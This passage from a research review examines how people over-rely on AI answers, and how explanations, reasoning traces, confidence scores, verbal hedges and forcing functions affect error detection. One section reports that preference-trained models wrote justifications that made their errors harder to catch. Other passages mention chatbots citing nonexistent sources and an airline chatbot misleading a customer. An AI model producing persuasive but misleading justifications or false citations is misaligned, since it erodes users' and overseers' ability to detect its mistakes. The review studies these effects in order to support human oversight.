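Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which could alert readers to the mistake. For example, one stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Participants agreed with Theta in 69.7% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself and in 83.3% when it did not. A smaller, earlier fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, with 16 people per condition, had similar results.

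The contradictions arose by accident and concerned only three questions, so something else about those questions might explain the difference. Even with the evidence against an answer on the screen, seven in ten people still accepted it. They could have checked the answer by dividing one number by another, but they had to think of doing so.

### Do reasoning traces reveal a wrong answer?

A reasoning trace contains more to check than a one-paragraph explanation. Palod and colleagues tested whether seeing the trace helps people catch errors when they can follow a solution but couldn't produce it. They recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full trace is visible. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents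 for each correct judgement.

The 125 participants were split evenly between five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The summary and the arguments came from other models.

The paper reports overall accuracy and *recall*, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of the right answers accepted and the wrong answers rejected. Therefore

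wrong answers rejected = 2 × accuracy − right answers accepted.

*False trust*, the measure in the paper's title, is the share of accepted answers that were actually wrong.

| Shown to participants | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.9% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 44.8% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 47.8% | 43.6% |
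| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 75.0% | 41.6% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53.1% | 40.9% |

People who saw the trace caught about as many wrong answers as people who saw no reasoning. Another table in the paper implies slightly different figures, but the rejection rates are still nearly equal, at 46.0% with the trace and 45.8% without. The trace did make people accept more of the right answers. The rejection rate was noticeably higher only among people who saw arguments for and against, by six or seven points. That difference is only suggestive, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and with that many, chance alone can produce a gap of around 14 points between two groups.

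Palod and colleagues' data support the claim that traces and one-sided explanations made people accept more answers without helping them catch the wrong ones. They conclude more broadly that these explanations create false trust, but by their own measure, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. In a footnote, they suggest that this group knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones without help. That is plausible, but it means that every kind of explanation reduced false trust.

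The paper also describes two-sided arguments as the only condition that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, yet the trace group was exactly as accurate as the two-sided group. The two groups made different mistakes. Two-sided arguments would suit a task where accepting an error does serious harm, and the trace would work better where most answers are right.

It isn't clear how the two-sided arguments worked. In the paper's example, DeepSeek's answer to a calculus problem is correct. The case against it lists possible slips, such as getting a sign wrong, but doesn't identify any in the answer. Objections like these could make people suspicious of every answer, but that doesn't fit the results well either, because this group also accepted somewhat more right answers than the answer-only group.

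Participants were poor judges of faithfulness. In 83% of cases, they reported that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But a different model had written that argument afterwards, knowing only the problem and the answer. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56% compared with 67%). They gave these ratings after judging the answers, so the ratings may reflect their opinion of the answer as much as of the trace.

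### Finding the faulty step

People can also look for a mistake in the reasoning itself. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 participants one picture with a short scenario, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the steps leading to the verdict. The researchers had edited some of the reasoning so that it skipped a key step, contradicted itself or mentioned something that wasn't there. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

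Participants reported an error in 69% of the reasoning chains with a contradiction, 66% of those with invented details and 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the sound chains, so the true detection rate for missing steps is below 39%. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but they have to work out that a step is missing. Missing steps were also the most common fault in the unedited reasoning that the researchers examined from six current models.

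People who missed the error trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Those who noticed it averaged 1.99. So people trusted the system less when they saw a flaw, but had difficulty seeing it. Outside an experiment, they would probably notice fewer errors, since nobody would ask them whether the reasoning contained one. Some participants may also have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating.

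Much higher success rates are possible. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve the same arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats, using about four steps on average. They planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the solutions and asked 50 people to find the faulty step. Four of the formats compare as follows:

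| Format | Chosen as overall favourite | Planted error located | False alarms on sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The most popular format was among the worst for finding errors. Bansal and colleagues had found a similar mismatch with predictive AI. For both generative and predictive AI, people's preferences seem to be a poor guide to what helps them check the output.

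The 95.5% figure is probably too high. Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, with errors planted in only some of them, so participants could spot a mistake by comparing a faulty version with a correct one. Each percentage also comes from fewer than 50 judgements. The solutions were also very short compared with real reasoning traces. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites one small reasoning model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens, or pieces of words, on mathematical questions.

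Few users will read that much text to check one answer. Felder and colleagues built a tool that divides a reasoning trace into labelled phases, which users can open for detail. Their 18 participants understood the model's strategy better and with less effort when they used the tool than when they read the raw text. But the study measured comprehension, and people can follow reasoning without noticing that it is wrong.

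### When a chatbot explains a predictive model

Studies of LLM explanations can't easily separate the effect of fluent conversation from the effect of the explanation's content. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) came close by adding a chatbot to a predictive system. ("XAI" means explainable AI.) The 306 participants judged ten loan applications with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. They made one decision before seeing the model's prediction and another after, so the researchers could calculate adoption and resistance rates.

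One group saw only the prediction. The other four could also use the same five standard explanation methods, which showed, for example, how much each fact mattered and what change would reverse the prediction. One of these groups used a dashboard, one used a chat with fixed menus, one used a similar chat that brought up the participant's own reasons, and one had a free-form conversation with an assistant running on GPT-4.

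| Explanations available through | Right advice adopted | Own right answers kept | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Menu-based chat | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Menu-based chat using the person's reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chat | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four ways of accessing explanations made people much more likely to give up a right answer when the model disagreed. Presenting the explanations in a menu-based chat instead of a dashboard made no significant difference, so a conversational format alone doesn't seem to be the cause. The GPT-4 group kept significantly fewer of their right answers than the dashboard group and did not adopt more right advice. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and all of them scored below the model's 70%.

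The GPT-4 group also understood the model less well. Participants named the three facts they thought were most important, and this group's choices were the worst match for the facts that actually drove the prediction. Lack of time was not the problem, since the group spent 62 minutes on the study on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard group. He and colleagues suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand something better than they do. That would fit the results, though the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

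This comes closest to a direct comparison between old and new explanations, because the task and the predictions stayed the same. But GPT-4 chose among the explanation methods and reworded their results, so the content changed along with the format. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their study plan. And with ten applications and a model that was right 70% of the time, each participant saw only about three wrong predictions, so individual rates of resisting them are very rough.

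### Does easy checking explain the exceptions?

The finding that explanations persuade people seems to carry over to generative AI. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers in the Theta experiment, and less resistant to wrong advice in the loan study. Studies from both periods also found exceptions, in which adding something to the answer helped people reject mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues attributed the exception in their maze experiments to how little effort it took to check the AI's path.

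If low effort for the reader were enough to help people catch errors, a short explanation from an LLM should work well. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. Participants had either the full article, three passages that a search program had matched to the extracted detail, or an LLM's explanation of the detail.

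From the published rates of accuracy and acceptance, one can work out roughly how each group treated right and wrong answers:

| Help available | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 84% | 81% |
| LLM explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 40% |

The LLM explanation was the quickest to use, but people caught only about half as many errors with it as with the passages. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because the LLM group made up for its missed errors by accepting nearly all the right answers. The LLM group also had more trust in the AI that had extracted the details, but it did not trust the explanation itself any more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

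Part of this result comes from the study's set-up. The researchers told the LLM to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A model asked to check the answers might have caught more errors. Even when told to justify each answer, the LLM sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong.

Still, the comparison suggests that, besides being easy, checking requires something to compare the answer with that doesn't just repeat the AI's claim. In the maze, people had the walls that a wrong path crossed. In the Brazil example, they had two population figures, and with the passages, they had the article's own words. An LLM's justification mostly just gave them more reasons to accept the AI's answer. This would also explain why missing steps are hard to notice, since they leave the reader with nothing to compare.

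When the answer was a place or a piece of technology, the kind of help made no detectable difference to how accurately people judged it. When it was a list or a summary, people with the full article judged it more accurately than people with the LLM explanation. People given a few passages rejected more right answers, possibly because the passages left out information needed to confirm a summary.

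Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, turned the question into a score for models. They call it *error verifiability*, meaning how well a justification lets a reader judge whether the answer is right. They first have a rater judge each answer without the justification. This sorts the answers into four kinds, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly. The rater then sees the justification as well, and the score is the average of the success rates for the four kinds:

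*v* = ¼ (errors missed before + errors caught before + right answers rejected before + right answers accepted before),

where each term is the share of that kind that the rater now judges correctly. Someone who accepts everything scores 0.5, however accurate the model is, because they get all the right answers and none of the errors.

When 19 students judged solutions to competition maths problems, they were correct 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification. The group and the difference were both small, but the justifications did not help much. The rest of the study used other LLMs as raters, and their judgements agreed only moderately with the students'.

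On five sets of questions, the models that gave the most right answers tended to give the least verifiable justifications, mainly because raters caught fewer of their errors. Training models to write the responses people prefer, which is a common step, appeared to contribute. Before one model had this training, its justifications helped raters catch 72% of the errors they had missed when they saw only the answer. Afterward, the figure was 60%. If the same holds for human readers, better models will make fewer errors, but their justifications for those errors will be more convincing.

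Adding information from outside the original justification helped, but rewriting the justification in a different style did not. For maths problems, the added information came from comparing the solution with the model's other attempts, and for factual questions it came from an external fact-check. This agrees with the results for passages and population figures, although here too the raters were LLMs.

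Two of the exceptions are hard to explain this way. People who saw arguments for and against an answer had more to read and no outside evidence, yet they rejected more wrong answers than any other group. Theta's sources lowered agreement with wrong answers even though most people never opened one. Both effects might come from reminding people that the answer could be wrong, rather than from making it easier to check.

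None of these experiments varied how hard an LLM's claim was to check while keeping the evidence the same. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this for mazes, using two versions of the same path. A researcher could do it for LLMs by showing one group a passage next to the claim and giving another group a link to the same passage. If the first group rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, easier checking would be the likely reason.

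## Do confidence displays still show people when to trust an answer?

A confidence score can show people that an answer may be wrong, and it takes much less time to read than an explanation. Predictive models can usually supply one, because they calculate how probable each label is in order to choose one. In principle, people could follow the model when the score is high and use their own judgement when it is low.

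*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this with 72 crowd workers. The workers guessed whether people in US census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice rounds, each worker made 40 guesses. After each guess, they could keep their answer or use that of a classifier trained on the same data, and then they learned which was right. They earned five cents for each right answer and lost two for each wrong one. Half the workers also saw how many times out of ten the classifier was right about similar people.

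Workers who didn't see the classifier's confidence score used its answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw the score used the answer more often when the classifier's confidence was above 80%, so their trust followed its reliability more closely. But their final answers were not detectably more accurate.

Workers alone were right 65% of the time, and the classifier 75%. The cases with low confidence scores were also hard for the workers, who did worse than the classifier at every level of confidence. When the score was high, they mostly agreed with the classifier already, so seeing the score could change few of their answers. But in the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw a confidence score were more accurate with the AI than either was alone, perhaps because they were about as accurate as the AI and so could contribute more.

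### What calibration leaves out

Suppose a system answers ten questions and shows 80% beside each answer. If eight answers are right, the scores are calibrated, because the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. But every answer has the same score, so the user can't tell from the scores which two are wrong.

Now suppose another system shows 100% beside six of its ten answers and 50% beside the other four. If all six of the first group and two of the other four are right, this system is also calibrated and also gets eight answers right. But its user needs to check only the four answers marked 50%. The ability of confidence scores to separate right answers from wrong ones is called *discrimination*.

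Even good discrimination improves the result only if the user can improve on the doubtful answers. A user who also has a 50% chance of getting each of those four questions right gains nothing on average by replacing the system's answers. One who could get 90% of them right, perhaps by looking them up, would raise the expected total from 8 to 9.6. The workers in the income experiment were in the same position as the first user.

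### Where an LLM's confidence comes from

An LLM also calculates probabilities, but for the next word or piece of a word. If the model only has to write A, B, C or D, the probability of the letter works much like a classifier's score. In a paragraph, each word's probability reflects both doubt about the facts and the choice of wording. An answer about when the *Titanic* sank could begin with "It", "The" or "In", and a low probability for each doesn't show whether the year is likely to be right. Averaging the probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If 99 words in an answer each have a probability of 95% and a wrong date has a probability of 30%, the average is still 94%.

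A second method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly. If seven of ten attempts give the same answer, the confidence is 70%. This takes ten times as much computing, and with long answers it can be unclear which ones agree. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would score 100%.

The third method is to have the model state its confidence, either as a percentage or in words such as "I'm fairly sure". This takes little extra computation and works with any chatbot. But the statement is also generated text, and it may not match the probabilities or the rate of agreement.

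*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared these methods in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. To measure calibration, the researchers grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The probability the model assigned to its chosen letter was the best calibrated overall, followed by agreement across ten attempts, then verbal hedges. Stated percentages were the worst calibrated. They were often multiples of five and sometimes fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among four options.

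The models' underlying probabilities were also less well calibrated when the models were asked to hedge. The average gap between the probability assigned to the answer's letter and actual accuracy was 11 percentage points when the models only chose an answer, and 28 points when they also had to express their confidence in words.

The ranking changed when some of the models had to answer without a list of options. Verbal hedges were then off by 49 points and the average probability of the words by 54. Errors that large would make either measure nearly useless to a reader.

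Those were small and medium-sized models, and the best commercial ones are far more capable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested commercial models on a range of tasks and found that they were still overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who relied on the models' stated confidence would therefore get too little warning on hard questions, where mistakes are most likely.

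### Does "possible" mean the same to a model and a reader?

A verbal hedge can also mislead because the reader takes it to mean a different probability than the model does. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give each of 11 probability expressions a number from 0 to 100, and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but generally gave them higher values. People's average values for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to 85, compared with about 96 for the models.

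The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The human average is misleading, because some people put "possible" near zero and others near 50. If a chatbot describes a side effect as possible, one patient may dismiss it while another thinks there is about an even chance of it, so no single number for the model would match both interpretations.

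Terranova and colleagues also found variation between languages. They asked native speakers what range of confidence an AI's wording suggested. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest hedges as more confident than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read the strongest hedges as less confident. These comparisons are rough because only seven to ten people per language gave usable answers, but they suggest that a hedge can change in strength even when it is translated correctly.

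Choosing the right word for a known probability is a separate problem. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine LLMs sets of 100 simulated estimates of risks such as floods. The models had to choose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how uncertain the estimate was. A score of 1 meant that a model used the whole range of phrases and that their order always matched the order of the numbers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, where no model scored above 0.40. To describe uncertainty, the models mostly used phrases such as "somewhat certain", even when the researchers gave them the exact figures.

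The uncertainty scores are low partly because none of the simulated estimates in the test was very uncertain. For a risk near 50%, the standard deviation ranged from about two to seven percentage points, and a cautious human might also call all of these "somewhat certain". When the researchers measured uncertainty by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still well below its score for likelihood. The weakness therefore seems real, but smaller than the main score indicates.

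### How hedges changed belief and reliance

Readers react strongly to small differences in wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The rate was 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's", although many writers would use that phrase interchangeably with "I'm pretty sure it's".

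If an answer has no hedge, people have to judge its reliability from the rest of the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's judgements with the models' own probabilities. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with an LLM's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

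The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the first experiment, participants saw the models' ordinary explanations:

| Model | Discrimination from the model's probabilities | Discrimination from people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
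| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information that their explanations did not convey. People also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions, partly because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set and PaLM2 on 50%, and participants had little reason to expect such poor results.

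A second experiment varied the hedges and the length of the explanations. People's estimates were lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure", and highest after "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their estimates but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

To see what honest hedges might achieve, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the hedge happened to match the model's probability. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. This closely resembles the result with the income classifier. Across the exam experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one they were right only 33% of the time.

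But the matching was simulated. The researchers had assigned the hedges each participant saw without regard to the model's confidence, so nobody could have learned from experience that the hedges were reliable. People might respond more strongly to a chatbot whose hedges usually proved justified.

Hedges have improved decisions in at least one experiment. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional LLM-based search engine. Some of the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", and others expressed it impersonally. According to the paper's summary, hedges reduced overreliance and made participants' own answers more accurate, most clearly when the hedges were in the first person.

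Microsoft's design guidance entry *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* cites this experiment in support of first-person hedges. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with actual users. The caution is sensible, because a hedge can reduce overreliance simply by making people doubt everything. When Bo and colleagues highlighted uncertain words in an experiment, people also rejected more of the right answers.

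### What people take "85% confident" to mean

A percentage avoids the vagueness of words like "possible", but people may still disagree about what it is a percentage of. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) explored this by interviewing eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. In March 2025, the researchers showed them designs for a chatbot that answered a question about a medicine's side effects. Some designs marked confidence as high or low, and others gave it as 85% or 30%.

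All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was. But they gave the figure several different meanings, and some switched between them during the interview. Applied to a score of 85%, the main ones would be:

- The answer has an 85% chance of being right.
- 85% of the answer's content is accurate.
- 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites.

One participant also took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. These readings call for different behaviour. If the question is about a drug dose, the first reading leaves a 15% chance that the dose is wrong. On the third, the answer could match its source closely and still be wrong because the source is wrong. The last gives the reader a reason not to check at all.

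Most of the eight participants preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact, particularly for health questions. Others objected that a percentage was vague unless the chatbot explained where it came from. Participants generally found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable. They considered high confidence in a wrong answer much worse, and one expected to stop using AI after such a mistake.

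Participants often also wanted sources, so they could see what the score was based on. They preferred a short passage from the source next to the claim over a link they would have to open. Some had followed a chatbot's links to websites that didn't exist. A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common these views are, but it is enough to show that a percentage alone is ambiguous.

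### One answer shown to 5,151 people

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested several displays on 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the answer versions were wrong. For example, the wrong plant advice was to water it every day, and the wrong starting dose was five times the right one.

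One group saw only the answer. Three others also saw the chatbot's confidence, shown as a small label, a percentage or a more prominent bubble. A fifth group saw icons for sources, and a sixth saw these icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

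The displays had small effects. People who saw a high-confidence display rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average, and those who saw a low-confidence display rated it at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the display affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Even people who saw a low-confidence display thought the answer was more likely accurate than not.

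The type of display mattered little too. Trust was slightly higher with the small label (by 0.13 standard deviations) and the source icons (by 0.16) than with the percentage. No display significantly changed trust compared with showing the answer alone. The interviewees' preference for percentages therefore didn't predict which display people would trust most, though more trust is not always better.

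Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between displays disappeared. Trust was then 1.94 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This is expected, because people who already know an answer is wrong don't need a confidence score to judge it. Outside an experiment, users often don't find out whether an answer is right, so they may act on the small differences in trust that exist before feedback.

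When people learned the truth, their trust fell by an average of 0.57 points if the chatbot had displayed high confidence and 0.41 if it had displayed low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that confident mistakes damage trust more and that designers should prefer cautious displays. The interviews support this. But the larger fall might also mean that the high-confidence display had raised trust at first, and that people then lost this extra trust.

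Two limits of the study matter for any comparison with predictive AI. Participants never had to use the answer, so the study measured perceptions rather than reliance. The researchers also paired both high and low confidence with right and wrong answers alike, so the displays gave no information about accuracy. Workers in the income experiment had a well-calibrated score and 60 rounds of feedback from which to learn how useful it was. Someone who sees one screenshot can't learn whether this chatbot's answers are more likely to be right when it shows "high confidence".

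### Explaining why the system is unsure

A display might be more useful if it explained why the model was uncertain. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues tested this in *Show me the evidence* (2026) with 208 people who assessed eight factual claims. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight LLM, labelled each claim true or false, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Everyone saw a certainty score and could open the two documents the model had used to reach its verdict.

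One group saw only the score. A second also saw reasons for the verdict, drawn from the documents. The third saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, such as a passage that conflicted with the claim. Participants then chose to use the verdict or to do more research:

| Shown with the verdict | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty score only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Score and reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
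| Score and reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups could be due to chance. If they are real, the reasons for uncertainty made people slightly more cautious about all the verdicts, right or wrong. Some participants found these explanations contradictory and confusing, which is a risk when an explanation lists passages for and against the same verdict.

The certainty score did affect decisions. People used 62.6% of verdicts with high scores and 46.5% of those with low scores. But the researchers had again balanced the scores across right and wrong verdicts, so following the score could not improve anyone's choices overall.

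The scores also show the ambiguity that the interviews revealed. In one case, the model judged a claim about windmills false "with 31% certainty". A participant who took this for a 31% chance of being right would have misunderstood it, because with only two possible verdicts, "true" would then have been the better choice. The researchers had calculated the score from how evenly the model's probabilities were split between "true" and "false".

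The evidence seems to have helped people most. They reported using it in 68% of their decisions, more than any other information. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened one. In the Theta experiment, by contrast, most participants never opened a link. In this study, the documents appeared on the same screen, and the task was to assess claims rather than answer questions. Either difference could explain why people read more.

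Participants may have read the explanations in place of some documents. Among people who saw only the score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. The groups with explanations did not make detectably worse choices. Choosing "do more research" carried no penalty and could be sensible even when the verdict was right, so these figures are not directly comparable with overreliance rates from other experiments.

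### Do people check outside experiments?

A warning is useful only if people act on it. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. When asked about checking the answers, 947 said they sometimes did, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had written. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common.

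People wanted warnings most where mistakes could be serious. For health advice, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 77% for legal matters and 42% for role-playing and games. Most people (79%) were also at least moderately confident that they could judge answers for themselves. Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had discrimination scores of about 0.6, which suggests that some of this confidence is misplaced, although they were not allowed to look anything up.

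Self-reports can't show how thoroughly people check answers or whether they find the mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) therefore distinguishes between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it. Someone might suspect an error but be too busy to check, or check and still miss it. The review concerns chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's customer-service assistant.

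Field studies of such chatbots are rare, so most of the evidence comes from related experiments. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examined reliance, but six examined checking and only two examined suspicion. When a warning fails to change reliance, researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it, didn't bother to check, or checked without success, and each failure would need a different remedy.

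General warnings have the weakest record. In one trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by a particular false claim. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, judging by the woodpecker results in the bird-identification task.

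Such notices may not protect the organisation either. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the customer could have found the correct information elsewhere on the airline's website.

Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the subject of an answer to see whether people check answers on riskier subjects more closely. The experiment with 5,151 people did vary the subject, and participants trusted the medical answers less than the other two kinds. It did not measure whether this lower trust would lead anyone to check a medical answer, for example by looking up a dose.

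## Does making people think first still reduce overreliance?

A cognitive forcing function makes users wait, answer a question or commit to a judgement before they can go on, so it is harder to ignore than a warning or a confidence score. The idea comes from medicine, where many wrong diagnoses result from bias or from putting the facts together badly, even when the doctor has the necessary knowledge. A checklist can interrupt this kind of thinking, and so can asking the doctor to pause and rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

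The reasoning behind forcing functions comes from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Fast thinking usually works and takes little effort, so people use slow thinking sparingly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people therefore rarely examine each AI recommendation and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. If so, a better explanation won't help someone who doesn't read it. Forcing functions make it harder to skip the thinking, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues focused on making answers easier to check.

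### Delaying advice about carbohydrates

Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea on a predictive task with 199 US crowd workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice had about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrate on the plate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

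Some participants saw the AI's suggestions immediately, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. Others saw the same information through one of three forcing functions:

- **On demand.** Participants saw the suggestions only if they clicked a button.
- **Update.** Participants made their own choice, then saw the suggestions and could change their answer.
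- **Wait.** A message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestions appeared after 30 seconds.

The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the main results combine them:

| | No AI | Suggestions shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
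| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient by 16 percentage points. On questions that the AI got wrong, seeing its suggestions immediately lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points compared with having no AI, and forcing functions reduced that loss by only 19 points. When the researchers scored the ingredient and the replacement together, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

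Forcing functions greatly improved accuracy on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong, but did not improve overall accuracy. This may be because people with forcing functions did slightly worse when the AI was right. By a rough calculation from rounded averages, they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time on those questions, instead of 72%.

According to the paper's summary, participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The evidence only partly supports this. Participants rated forcing functions as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the differences in trust, preference and difficulty could be due to chance. The summary relies on a correlation between trusting and liking a design less and doing better when the AI was wrong. Some participants may have trusted a design less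 because they had noticed the AI's mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing functions mainly help people who enjoy thinking hard. The worry is reasonable, but their experiment gives it only modest support. They split participants at the midpoint of a questionnaire on this trait. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% in the half who enjoyed it more, and from 50% to 37% in the other half, where the drop was not significant. But the two drops, 20 and 13 points, are not very different, and both halves improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

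### Writing an answer instead of choosing one

A person who chooses an ingredient can easily compare their choice with the AI's, but written answers give people more ways to use the advice. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, studied this with 34 people at their own company, IBM. Each participant wrote replies to eight questions that employees might ask a human resources department, such as whether they could use a company credit card for a personal hotel booking. Each question came with a policy document, averaging about 555 words, and a suggested reply from Flan-T5-XXL, a 2022 Google language model, or a version of it adapted to the task. Four of the suggestions were hallucinations, meaning they sounded relevant but had no basis in the document.

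Each participant had one of three forcing functions in half of their tasks. The first made participants write a reply before seeing the suggestion, the second made them read the document before seeing the question, and the third highlighted sentences in the document that resembled the suggested reply.

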